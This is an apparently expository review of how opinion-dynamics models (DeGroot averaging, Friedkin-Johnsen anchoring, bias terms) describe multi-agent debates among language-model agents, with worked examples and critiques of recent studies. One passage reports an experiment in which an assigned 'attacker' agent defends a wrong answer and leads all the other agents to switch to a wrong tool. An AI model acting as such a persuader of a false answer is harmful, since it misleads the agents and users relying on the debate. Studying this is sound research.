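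A step in their proof shows how close the model is to averaging. Let pᵢ be agent i's belief, Sᵢ its total count, and nᵢ the number of agents it reads, including itself. Its expected belief after the next update is:

(Sᵢ pᵢ + the sum of the beliefs of the agents it reads) / (Sᵢ + nᵢ)

This is a weighted average of beliefs, so in expectation the agent takes a DeGroot step. In the example, where S = 5 and n = 3, each agent gives a weight of 0.125 to each of the other two and 0.75 to itself. After one round, its total count is 8 and its self-weight rises to 0.82. Agents therefore become harder to move as the debate goes on, whereas DeGroot's weights stay fixed. Under the symmetry condition, the average of the beliefs an agent reads equals its own belief, so the DeGroot step leaves that belief unchanged.

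The condition holds for identical agents that all read one another, which is the standard debate protocol. It also holds for agents that read only themselves and for separate groups of identical agents with no links between them. It can fail on a line of three agents, the network in the running example. Choi and colleagues start all three with counts of 1 and 1 and suppose that only the agent at one end answers correctly. The beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their average is 0.383, so the middle agent's expected belief after the next round is about 0.394, below its current 0.4.

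That change is small, and a group's average belief can be a martingale even when its members' beliefs are not. If the agents differ but all read one another and have equal total counts, the more accurate agents' confidence in the right answer can fall in expectation while the others' rises, leaving the group's expected average unchanged. Similarly, the influence-weighted average in DeGroot's model stays constant.

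### What happened to accuracy

To check the theorem, Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of five fully connected agents in each of five rounds, and they describe the results as essentially flat. For the Qwen2.5-7B agents, that description fits four of the seven benchmarks, where accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less between the first and last rounds. On arithmetic and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by four to five points. On formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks more like a downward drift than a fair game.

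The series may also leave out the largest change, because the paper's round 1 comes after the agents have read one another's initial answers. Qwen agents working alone got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with an average of 54% in round 1.

Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test on formal logic with a sparse network, where theory does not guarantee a martingale. They repeated the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before that round. In six such comparisons, three with Qwen agents and three with Llama agents, accuracy changed by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, rising in five and falling in one.

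Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if it leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged, because it makes the agents' errors less independent. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If a debate first brings all five to the same answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

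The results in *Debate or Vote* fit this account. The fully connected Qwen agents already trailed voting after two rounds, with an average accuracy of 73.8%, and fell to 71.1% after three rounds and 70.5% after five. For Llama 3.1 8B, voting reached 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most about 1.5 points. Debate did better than voting on professional medicine questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, reaching up to 84.2% compared with 82.4%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

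The method of extracting answers from the text also affected the comparison. Choi and colleagues told every agent to state its final answer in a fixed format, and found that voting beat two rounds of debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Part of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to extract.

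### Replies that break the symmetry

The martingale theorem assumes that agents count every answer equally and that their beliefs are symmetric. The counting model does not account for the quality of an argument. If right answers influence agents more than wrong ones do, expected accuracy can rise.

Choi and colleagues tested an artificial rule under which an agent that had once given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Applying this rule requires knowing the right answer, so they also tried two rules based on the majority's answer. Under one, agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, and under the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both majority-based rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat a simple vote on average.

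Confidence is a more practical signal. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents add each answer to their counts in proportion to its stated confidence. They prove that this raises the expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are more often right. In the three-agent example, if right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, the expected belief after one round is about 0.64 instead of 0.60.

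Language models are often overconfident. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy, and to use other agents' confidence when revising their answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, these agents beat a majority vote of untrained agents on all eight test sets, by between 0.2 and 3.9 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, they did so on seven of the eight.

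Some of this gain may come from the additional training. A comparison group of Qwen agents learned to choose the best answer without a reward for accurate confidence, and it did slightly better than the confidence-trained agents on two of the eight test sets. That group also had the advantage of more varied initial answers.

The same paper separately proposes starting debates with more varied answers. The researchers sampled ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to be as different as possible. This raised the share of Qwen debates with at least one correct initial answer from 79% to 91%. The method doesn't change the update rule, so beliefs in the counting model remain a martingale once the debate begins.

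In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) include "private critique" in their model, meaning an agent's own judgement of the arguments it has read. The critique adds to the agent's counts alongside its neighbours' answers. The agent's expected belief in the right answer rises if the share of the critique's additions that go to that answer is larger than the agent's current belief in it. If an agent in the three-agent example added one extra count, always to the right answer, its expected belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.644.

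The benefit shrinks as the debate continues, because each addition is a smaller part of a growing total. If the critique kept the same advantage, the expected gain would fall from 0.044 in the first round to 0.031 in the second and 0.024 in the third. The agents' answers also become more alike. In Liu and colleagues' bound on the error of a majority vote, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent voters. They therefore expect accuracy to rise in the early rounds, peak and possibly fall, and they found this pattern on three of four mathematics benchmarks.

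They also trained models to practise critique by showing each model two of its own solutions to a problem and rewarding a correct final answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, agents based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 54.2% in a vote and 53.6% after a round of debate. With the added critique practice, they averaged 56.7% and 61.6%. The practice improved the initial answers and turned a small loss from debate into a gain of 4.9 points.

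Who reads whom can also break the symmetry. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one leader answers first and consults another agent only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest doubt. Only the leader revises, so its belief generally differs from the average of the beliefs it reads, and the martingale theorem no longer applies.

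A belief that is free to drift can move away from the right answer as well as toward it, so this alone does not make debate helpful. To prove a gain, Yoa and colleagues assume that a consulted agent is sometimes right when the leader is in doubt, that reading a right answer makes the leader more accurate, and that consulting does no harm otherwise. Suppose the leader is in doubt on 30% of questions, finds a right answer among the agents it consults on half of those, and becomes 20 percentage points more accurate when it does. The guaranteed improvement over working alone is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or three percentage points.

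## Friedkin-Johnsen anchoring and lasting disagreement

DeGroot averaging does not explain why members of a well-connected group can read one another's opinions round after round and still disagree. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* that each member stays anchored to its starting opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that, unlike many models of opinion formation, this one is supported by experiments on small and medium-sized groups of people. Two studies from early 2026 report that it also fits language-model agents. The equation closely matches the agents' opinions, but that is little evidence that the agents are anchored to what they first said.

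### Where anchored opinions settle

When β is zero, the combined update rule keeps only the averaging and the pull toward the starting opinion:

x(t+1) = c W x(t) + a x(0), with c + a = 1

Opinions stop changing when the rule returns the same numbers that went into it. If x* stands for these opinions, then x* = c W x* + a x(0). Moving the term with W to the left gives (I − c W) x* = a x(0), where I is the identity matrix, and therefore:

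x* = a (I − c W)⁻¹ x(0)

When a is above zero, c is below one. No eigenvalue of c W is larger than c in absolute value, so the inverse exists and the opinions always approach x*.

In the running example, let a = 0.2 and c = 0.8. Averaging alone would move agent 1's opinion from 0.9 to 0.62 in the first round. With the anchor, the opinion becomes 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.676.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Final opinion | Final opinion without anchoring |
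|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Agent 2 | 0.200 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.425 |
| Agent 3 | 0.400 | 0.336 | 0.351 | 0.366 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.425 |

Agents 2 and 3 end up close together, while agent 1 stays about 0.2 above them, even though every agent still responds to the others' opinions. In each further round, averaging alone would pull agent 1 down to 0.493, but its anchor brings it back up to 0.575.

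Anchored opinions also settle sooner. As the gap between agents 1 and 3 approaches its final size, the remaining change is multiplied by c × ρ = 0.48 each round, compared with 0.6 for DeGroot averaging. A debate in which opinions quickly stop changing has therefore not necessarily reached agreement.

The steady state can also be written as a sum:

x* = a x(0) + a c W x(0) + a c² W² x(0) + …

The terms W x(0), W² x(0), … are the opinions that DeGroot averaging would produce after one round, two rounds and so on. The weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, … add up to one, so an anchored group ends at a weighted average of its whole DeGroot history. A weaker anchor puts more weight on late rounds, when the agents nearly agree. With a = 0.05, agents 1 and 3 would end only 0.06 apart.

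Anchoring only adds starting opinions to the average, so anchored agents' opinions, like those of DeGroot agents, can never leave the range of the starting opinions. Pokharel and Dantu observed agents from some model families with opinions outside that range.

### Unequal anchors

The matrix a (I − c W)⁻¹ gives the weight of each starting opinion in each final one. Agent 1's final opinion is 50% its own starting opinion, 38% agent 2's and 12% agent 3's. In the group's mean final opinion, the three starting opinions have shares of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. Proskurnikov and Tempo call this share an agent's influence centrality. The shares are more equal than the DeGroot influences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because each anchor adds weight to a starting opinion that might otherwise have little. As a approaches one, all three shares approach a third.

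Agents may also differ in how strongly they hold on to their first opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo give each agent a susceptibility, λᵢ = 1 − aᵢ, and place these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. The steady state becomes:

x* = (I − ΛW)⁻¹ (I − Λ) x(0)

If agent 1's initial-opinion weight rises to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.2, the opinions settle at 0.770, 0.446 and 0.428. Agent 1 stays closer to its initial opinion, and the others keep responding to that higher opinion, so they end higher too. Agent 1's share in the group's mean rises from 0.27 to 0.43, and the mean rises from 0.443, slightly against the proposal, to 0.548, slightly in favour.

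An anchor's effect depends on its strength relative to the other anchors. If only agent 1 were anchored, however weakly, the whole group would eventually settle at 0.9. Lasting disagreement in a connected group therefore requires at least two agents with different anchors. Proskurnikov and Tempo picture each anchor as an extra participant who never changes its mind and whom only one agent can hear.

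### Two look-alikes of anchoring

Proskurnikov and Tempo also allow anchors to come from sources other than the first opinions, such as the media. These anchors replace x(0) in the steady state, so the final opinions no longer depend on the first ones. If all three agents had an anchor of 0.95, they would all settle at 0.95, even though it is outside their starting range.

An agent may also be slow to change because it gives its own latest opinion a large weight, which Abedini and colleagues call belief retention. Retention delays agreement without preventing it. Suppose the agents have no anchors but each gives its own latest opinion a weight of 0.9, with the other weights reduced in proportion. After ten rounds, agents 1 and 3 are 0.17 apart, almost as far as the 0.19 in the anchored group, so the final opinions of a ten-round debate are not enough to tell the two groups apart. After 30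 rounds, the gap is 0.02 without anchors and still 0.19 with them.

Language models show some tendency to keep their current opinion. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) estimates that having given a verdict on a moral dilemma multiplies the odds that an agent gives it again in the next round by 8.3 for GPT agents, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. These figures are not evidence of attachment to the first verdict, because an agent that has changed its mind holds on to its new verdict in the same way.

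### Six model families over ten rounds

Abedini and colleagues make the broadest claim for the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which they say describes standard language-model agents "surprisingly accurately". They write the update in three parts:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is the agent's list of probabilities for the possible answers, and sᵢ is its innate belief. The first term pulls the agent toward sᵢ, the second keeps some of its latest belief, and the third moves it toward its neighbours. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.6, the terms have weights of 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, which is the anchored running example in another notation.

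The agents ran on six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. They debated 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, where they used the tools' names to choose the right software tool for a request. Every question had five options. The groups had four, six or eight members, arranged as a star, with one central agent connected to all the others, or as a complete network. One member, the attacker, was told to defend a wrong answer. After answering alone, the agents exchanged messages for ten rounds and stated their probabilities in each round.

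The researchers first fitted the equation to all ten rounds. For a harder test, they fitted it to only the first seven and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, feeding each prediction into the next. The table gives the average R² for each test.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, ten rounds described | CommonsenseQA, last three forecast | ToolBench, ten rounds described | ToolBench, last three forecast |
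|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.976 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.944 | 0.899 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.851 | 0.766 |

For Gemini on CommonsenseQA, the typical error in a stated probability was about 0.05 in the description and 0.06 in the forecast. For Ministral, the smallest of the six, it was 0.13 and 0.17. Forecasts improved slightly when the researchers re-estimated the parameters after each round. They take this as a sign that the agents' behaviour shifts somewhat during a debate, although more recent data would improve the forecasts of almost any fitted rule.

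These are good scores, but the test is easier than it looks. The R² appears to measure fit to the beliefs themselves, not to changes in them. For Gemini on CommonsenseQA, the reported error and R² together imply a variance of about 0.11. If one of five probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, their variance is 0.16, so most of the variance in the beliefs probably comes from the difference between one favoured answer and four rejected ones. The researchers also say that the debates usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a rule that predicts no change could do well on the last three.

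Abedini and colleagues do not compare their equation with any such baseline or fit DeGroot averaging, which is the same equation with γ set to zero. They cite the failure of DeGroot averaging in the debates of Yazici and colleagues, but those debates used different topics, different prompts and a different model. Without the comparison, the scores are not evidence that the innate belief improves the fit. The paper also does not report the estimated values of γ, which would help because values near zero would mean the innate belief is unnecessary.

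The number of free parameters is also uncertain. Read literally, the equations for six agents have eight to ten, depending on the network and the attacker's place in it. Estimating the innate beliefs as well would add 24, four for each agent. The paper does not specify whether the fit does this, and its appendix on the fitting procedure has a heading but no text. The forecasts rule out the worst kind of overfitting, but they continue the same debates, so they cannot show whether the parameters would apply to a different one.

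### What the innate belief could be

Abedini and colleagues let the innate belief stand for an agent's training or instructions, but in their list of symbols they define it as the agent's belief before deliberation. In their experiment, the two definitions are nearly equivalent for every agent except the attacker. An ordinary agent's first answer is the one the model gives when it works on the question alone, so a pull toward that answer is also a pull toward the model's own view.

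Attachment to the first answer is the less likely explanation, given what the prompts contain. In each round, the program writes a new prompt with the question, the neighbours' views, and the agent's previous answer, belief and short memory note, but it does not repeat the first answer. An agent that returned to its first answer in round six would probably have worked the question out again and reached the same result.

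In one example debate, the agents show hardly any return to their first answers. A user wants to send a text message and check an account balance, and all five ordinary Gemini agents initially choose a tool named SMS_v2. The attacker insists that an internal naming scheme makes petFood the right tool, and all five switch to it by the second round. The reported probabilities for SMS_v2 fall from 0.7 at the start to 0.005 or less at the end, so any weight the first answers kept in the final ones was below 1%. DeGroot averaging with one agent that never changes its opinion would describe this debate as well as the Friedkin-Johnsen model does.

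In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent that reads no one else's opinion never changes its own if its anchor is its first opinion, because its latest opinion and its anchor are then the same number. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. They counted 3,277 of the 5,200 answers as stable, so more than a third changed without any peer influence. First answers that change on reconsideration are poor anchors, though the model was unsure on these questions and would presumably change its answers less often on easier ones.

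Assigned stances make the two pulls easier to separate, and Probine and colleagues, who used them, estimated initial-opinion weights close to zero.

The instructions may also have made the agents in Abedini and colleagues' debates behave more regularly. The researchers stress that the agents do not calculate with the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, but the prompts come close to supplying its parameters. They tell highly agreeable agents to shift their belief by 70–80% when a peer gives any reasoning. Moderately agreeable agents should shift by 30–40% if a peer exposes a real gap in their argument, and by at most 5–10% otherwise. A linear rule also assumes that agents move by a fixed proportion. The fit shows that agents with such instructions behave roughly linearly, but it does not show how agents without them would behave.

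Other researchers have built on this result. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) assumes that the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes debating agents, but lets each agent's contribution to the outcome vary with the question.

### Debates with and without a reminder

If an agent's attachment to its first opinion depends on seeing it, an experimenter can induce that attachment by keeping the opinion in view. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of debate. In the first, each agent saw its own previous message and those of the other agents. In the second, each agent also saw its own first message throughout. They fitted DeGroot averaging to the first kind and the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the second.

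The topic was "What kind of person is Noah?" Noah is invented, so a model should have no settled view of him. Five agents, each starting with a different stance from strongly positive to strongly negative, wrote short posts for 20 rounds. A program trained on 124 million tweets converted each post into a sentiment score. In the main comparison, all five agents ran on the same model. The residuals in the table measure the total error of each fit, so lower is better.

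| Model | DeGroot residual, without reminder | Friedkin-Johnsen residual, with reminder | Average susceptibility | Implied initial-opinion weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.107 | 0.277 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 | 0.978 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

DeGroot averaging has the lower residual for every language model, but He and colleagues point out that the two columns come from different conversations. The lower residual therefore does not make DeGroot the better theory, since the more general Friedkin-Johnsen model could not have fitted the same conversations worse. The comparison shows that agents with a reminder were harder to describe, even with a more flexible equation. The researchers do not report fitting both equations to both kinds of debate,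 which would have shown how much the anchor contributes.

The susceptibilities are more informative. Even when shown their first post as a reminder, the agents gave it only 2% to 18% of the weight on average. GPT-4o mini was the most anchored, and Mistral Large was the most susceptible. With this reminder, the weight that agents gave their own latest opinions fell for Qwen and DeepSeek and rose for the other three models.

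He and colleagues then put the different models in one group. DeepSeek started strongly positive, GPT-4o mini positive, Qwen neutral, Mistral negative and Llama strongly negative. Only Mistral had a noticeable anchor, with a susceptibility of 0.86, while the other four had values of 1 or just below it. Mistral had been the most susceptible model when each was grouped with copies of itself.

Taken at face value, these estimates also predict that the mixed group will slowly come to agree, even though the fitted equation has the Friedkin-Johnsen form, which allows lasting disagreement. Every other agent reads Mistral directly or through intermediaries, and their anchors to their own first opinions are negligible, so all of them should eventually settle close to Mistral's first opinion.

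Such estimates need caution because they rest on little data. The Friedkin-Johnsen fit estimates 25 parameters from the 95 changes observed in a 20-round conversation. Once the agents' scores are close together, many different sets of weights predict almost the same next score. The mixed group's results look unstable for this reason, since DeepSeek gives Qwen a weight of 0.76 in the DeGroot fit but zero in the Friedkin-Johnsen fit. He and colleagues tried only one assignment of stances in the mixed group and warn that others may give different patterns. They also report no test on held-out rounds or conversations.

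### Anchors by design

Some researchers choose the anchor's strength themselves. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 agents with a Friedkin-Johnsen simulation in which neutral agents give half the weight to their first opinion and biased agents never move. That weight is far above the 2% to 18% that He and colleagues estimated. If the Llama agents drift further toward their biased neighbours than the simulated ones do, they may simply have weaker anchors.

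*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) builds the anchor into the agents. Each agent carries a numerical belief, and after every message a formula moves that belief toward the evidence in the message and, if the designer chooses, back toward the starting belief. A single step is exactly a Friedkin-Johnsen update, so the anchoring in these groups was designed in and is not a finding about language models.

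Anchoring did have a practical benefit in this design. The models distorted beliefs when putting them into words, each in a different way. Llama-4-Scout shifted beliefs downward, two GPT-5.4 models exaggerated them in both directions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified the negative ones. In groups without anchors, an uneven distortion built up over the rounds into a confident consensus on the wrong value. Anchored groups of the same models stayed close to the result the theory predicts for undistorted messages.

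Suppose distortion makes every average 0.02 too high. With DeGroot averaging, the error grows by 0.02 a round and reaches 0.4 after 20 rounds. With Friedkin-Johnsen anchoring at a = 0.2, the anchor removes a fifth of the accumulated error each round, so the error levels off at 0.08.

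## The pull toward the model's own opinion

Agents can drift toward an opinion that nobody assigned to them or argued for. The combined update rule represents this drift with the bias term b and its weight β. In experiments by Probine and colleagues, the bias term improved predictions far more than anchoring did.

### Where a biased group settles

Suppose that averaging leaves the group's mean opinion unchanged, which happens when the weights each agent receives, including its own, also sum to one. If m₀ is the starting mean, the mean m(t) follows a simple rule:

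m(t+1) = c m(t) + a m₀ + β b

It stops changing when both sides are equal. Since 1 − c = a + β, the mean settles at:

m* = (a m₀ + β b) / (a + β)

The final mean is a weighted average of the starting mean and the bias term. For other weight matrices, the formula applies to the influence-weighted average rather than the mean. In the running example, that average starts at 0.425, slightly against the proposal. With a = 0.1, β = 0.2 and b = 0.8, it settles at 0.675, clearly in favour.

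The result depends on the size of β relative to a. If a is zero, the group always ends at b, and a small β only makes it get there more slowly. With β = 0.01, half the distance to b would remain after 69 rounds, so the pull could easily go unnoticed in a short debate.

For Gemma 3 agents discussing climate change, Probine and colleagues estimated a = 0.0051, β = 0.3075 and b = 0.3452, on a scale from -1 (against) to 1 (for). The formula gives these end points for two groups that start out unanimous:

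- All for: (0.0051 × 1 + 0.3075 × 0.3452) / 0.3126 = 0.36
- All against: (0.0051 × (−1) + 0.3075 × 0.3452) / 0.3126 = 0.32

The groups start at opposite ends of the scale and finish 0.03 apart. This final gap is the same for any weight matrix, because averaging identical opinions does not change them. A pull toward the model's own opinion could also explain the lopsided Bitcoin debates reported by Yazici and colleagues.

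### Agreement without listening

Subtracting one agent's update from another's cancels β b, so the value of b has no effect on the gap between their opinions. The bias weight β does affect the gap, because a larger β leaves less weight for the agents' current opinions. In the long run, the part of the disagreement that anchors don't preserve shrinks by a factor of c × ρ each round.

In the running example, ρ is 0.6. With β = 0.2 and no anchoring, the factor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A researcher who measured 0.48 and assumed DeGroot averaging would conclude that the agents gave one another more weight than they did.

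If the agents ignore one another, W is the identity matrix and ρ is 1, but disagreement still shrinks by the factor c each round. With a self-weight of 0.65 and a bias weight of 0.35, it halves in ln 2 / (−ln 0.65) ≈ 1.6 rounds. Exponential convergence therefore does not prove that the agents influence one another.

In the Gemma climate fit, an agent's neighbours have a total weight of 0.081 and its own opinion has a weight of 0.606. If the agents ignored their neighbours and added the 0.081 to the weight on their own opinions, their disagreement would halve in 1.8 time intervals. Listening to neighbours would shorten this only to about 1.4 intervals, even if every agent read every other agent.

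### Eight rules compared

Probine and colleagues ran groups of 30 agents on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B). The topics were climate change, gun control and vaccines. Some networks had random links, some had a few highly connected agents, and some had separate communities. Each run lasted about ten time intervals.

The researchers fitted eight rules. Four had no bias term: DeGroot averaging and Friedkin-Johnsen anchoring, each with and without extra weight for like-minded neighbours. Two more added a bias term to the two Friedkin-Johnsen versions. The last two left out interaction and kept the bias, one with a pull toward the starting opinion and one without.

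The table gives the fitted values for the fullest rule, which has anchoring, bias and extra weight for like-minded neighbours. The last three columns show the cumulative mean error, which is the gap between the predicted and observed group means, summed over a held-out run. The no-interaction rule in the last column includes the pull toward the starting opinion.

| Agents and topic | Weight on neighbours | Initial-opinion weight a | Bias weight β | Bias term b | Error, DeGroot | Error, fullest rule | Error, no interaction |
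|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.308 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, guns | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.371 | 0.57 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.309 | 0.68 | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, guns | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.261 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
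| Qwen3, climate | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, guns | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.269 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Adding the bias term reduced the error by up to 88%, with the largest reduction for Llama on vaccines. Anchoring alone hardly helped, as the Friedkin-Johnsen errors were within 1% of the DeGroot errors in every setting. The bias term helped least with Gemma on climate, where DeGroot averaging was already fairly accurate. The error in the mean fell by 16% in that setting, but the Wasserstein distance rose by 8%.

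The initial-opinion weight never exceeded 0.04. Even at the fitted values for Llama on vaccines, where anchoring is strongest relative to bias, groups that started at opposite ends of the two-unit scale would finish only 0.24 apart.

Llama agents gave their neighbours almost no weight on any topic, while the weight Gemma and Qwen agents gave theirs depended on the topic. Probine and colleagues suggest this may be because Llama is older, and newer training methods may teach models to attend more to the conversation. They note that three models are too few to establish this.

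The paper compares social influence with bias by dividing the weight on neighbours by βb. For Gemma on gun control, this ratio is 2.39, even though the weight on neighbours (0.165) is nearly equal to the weight on bias (β = 0.172). The ratio is high because b, the model's own opinion, is only 0.40, and it would grow without limit as that opinion approached neutral. Dividing by β alone avoids this problem.

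The no-interaction rule predicted the group mean about as well as the fullest rule, with errors that differed by no more than 5%. This is only weak evidence against social influence, because when averaging preserves the mean, the formula for m(t+1) contains c but not W. The predicted mean is then the same however much weight agents give their neighbours' opinions relative to their own.

Listening should affect the spread of opinions more. Yet here too, the no-interaction rule matched or beat the fullest rule, apart from negligible differences. In all nine settings, DeGroot averaging predicted the variance more accurately than any rule with both anchoring and bias. One possible reason is that a pull toward a single position removes differences in opinion, while the real agents, whose prompts kept repeating different stances, kept some of those differences.

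The result for the mean also held in a larger group of 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines. DeGroot averaging had a cumulative mean error of 1.29, compared with 0.15 for the fullest rule and 0.16 for the rule without interaction.

The large improvement from the bias term, b, is convincing, but the small differences among the rules that include it are not, because each test used only eight held-out starting configurations. The repeated stance reminders and the scoring method may also have affected the estimates, so Probine and colleagues treat b as a useful term in the equation that may combine the effects of the model's views, the prompts and the measurement.

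### Separating bias from interaction in pairs

Varying the partner's opinion while holding the agent's starting opinion fixed makes it easier to separate the partner's influence from the model's pull. Suppose an agent at 0 debates a partner at 2 and, separately, a partner at −2. If it moves to 0.4 in the first debate and stays at 0 in the second, the average move of 0.2 is the model's pull. The partner's influence adds 0.2 in the first debate and subtracts 0.2 in the second, a tenth of the distance to the partner in each case.

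*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* applies this idea to pairs of agents on six models. Brockers and colleagues assigned each agent one of five levels of agreement with a statement and had the pair exchange arguments for five rounds. After each round, they asked both agents for their opinions in a query that did not enter the agents' memory. They ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting levels on each of 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi.

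The experiments also included the negation of each statement, because a model may tend to agree with whatever it is asked. An agent that prefers Bach to Stravinsky should accept one version and reject the other. Agents running on DolphinMixtral, a model fine-tuned to remove its alignment training, drifted toward agreement with both. The fitted equation therefore has separate terms for agreeing with statements and for leaning toward a position on the topic. Another term covers the influence of the first speaker's opening opinion, but it explained very little.

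For all six models, the pull toward a position on the topic explained more of the opinion changes than any other term. Interaction came second for most models. It was relatively more important for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, but Brockers and colleagues caution that this is partly because those models had very weak biases. Agents on these two models changed their opinions least, and the Grok agents did not move closer together.

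The fitted pull also faded within a few rounds for most models, whereas the combined update rule assumes a constant β. Suppose β starts at 0.35 and decays by a factor of e every two rounds. Agents that ignore one another would then stop after covering about 64% of the distance to b, and 36% of their original disagreement would remain. They would appear anchored to their first opinions, although nothing pulled them back.

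If b is the model's own view, it should match the answer the model gives without an assigned stance. The two were positively correlated. For example, GPT-4o mini rated the statement that artificial intelligence is dangerous 1.00 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the fitted b was 0.97. But the wording of the statement matters. GPT-4o mini gave −1.00 both to the statement that only people who believe in God can be moral and to its negation. Either answer alone would have suggested a clear opinion, but together they cancel out, and the fitted b was close to neutral, at 0.06.

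To test what causes the pull, Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The position the agents drifted toward moved in the same direction as the training messages. It became negative for agents assigned to disagree strongly that climate change is important, which happened with none of the other models. This is direct evidence that training can produce the pull, although the test covered only one model and one topic.

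### Answers that change without peers

Experiments can also directly observe what an agent does alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* had GPT-4o agents reconsider the same first answers under three conditions: without peers, after seeing their peers' answers, and after seeing both their peers' answers and reasoning.

On the MMLU-Pro questions that had divided them, agents changed 37.0% of their answers without peer input, 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6% after seeing their peers' reasoning too. Of the 2,436 changes made after seeing peers' answers alone, 55.1% came from agents that also changed their answer without peer input, though not always to the same new answer. Attributing every change to the debate would therefore greatly exaggerate peer influence.

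Some peer influence remains after this correction. Of the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw its peers' choices. A no-interaction rule would miss these changes, which suggests that peers influence GPT-4o agents more in this setting than they influenced the Llama agents in the experiments by Probine and colleagues.

When agents change their answers without peers, they are not necessarily being pulled in one direction. Working alone, they corrected 727 answers, changed 452 from right to wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 744 cases. Overall, their answers shifted somewhat toward the correct ones, but much of the movement was not in that direction. A bias term describes only the average shift, and random changes alone do not bring a group to agreement.

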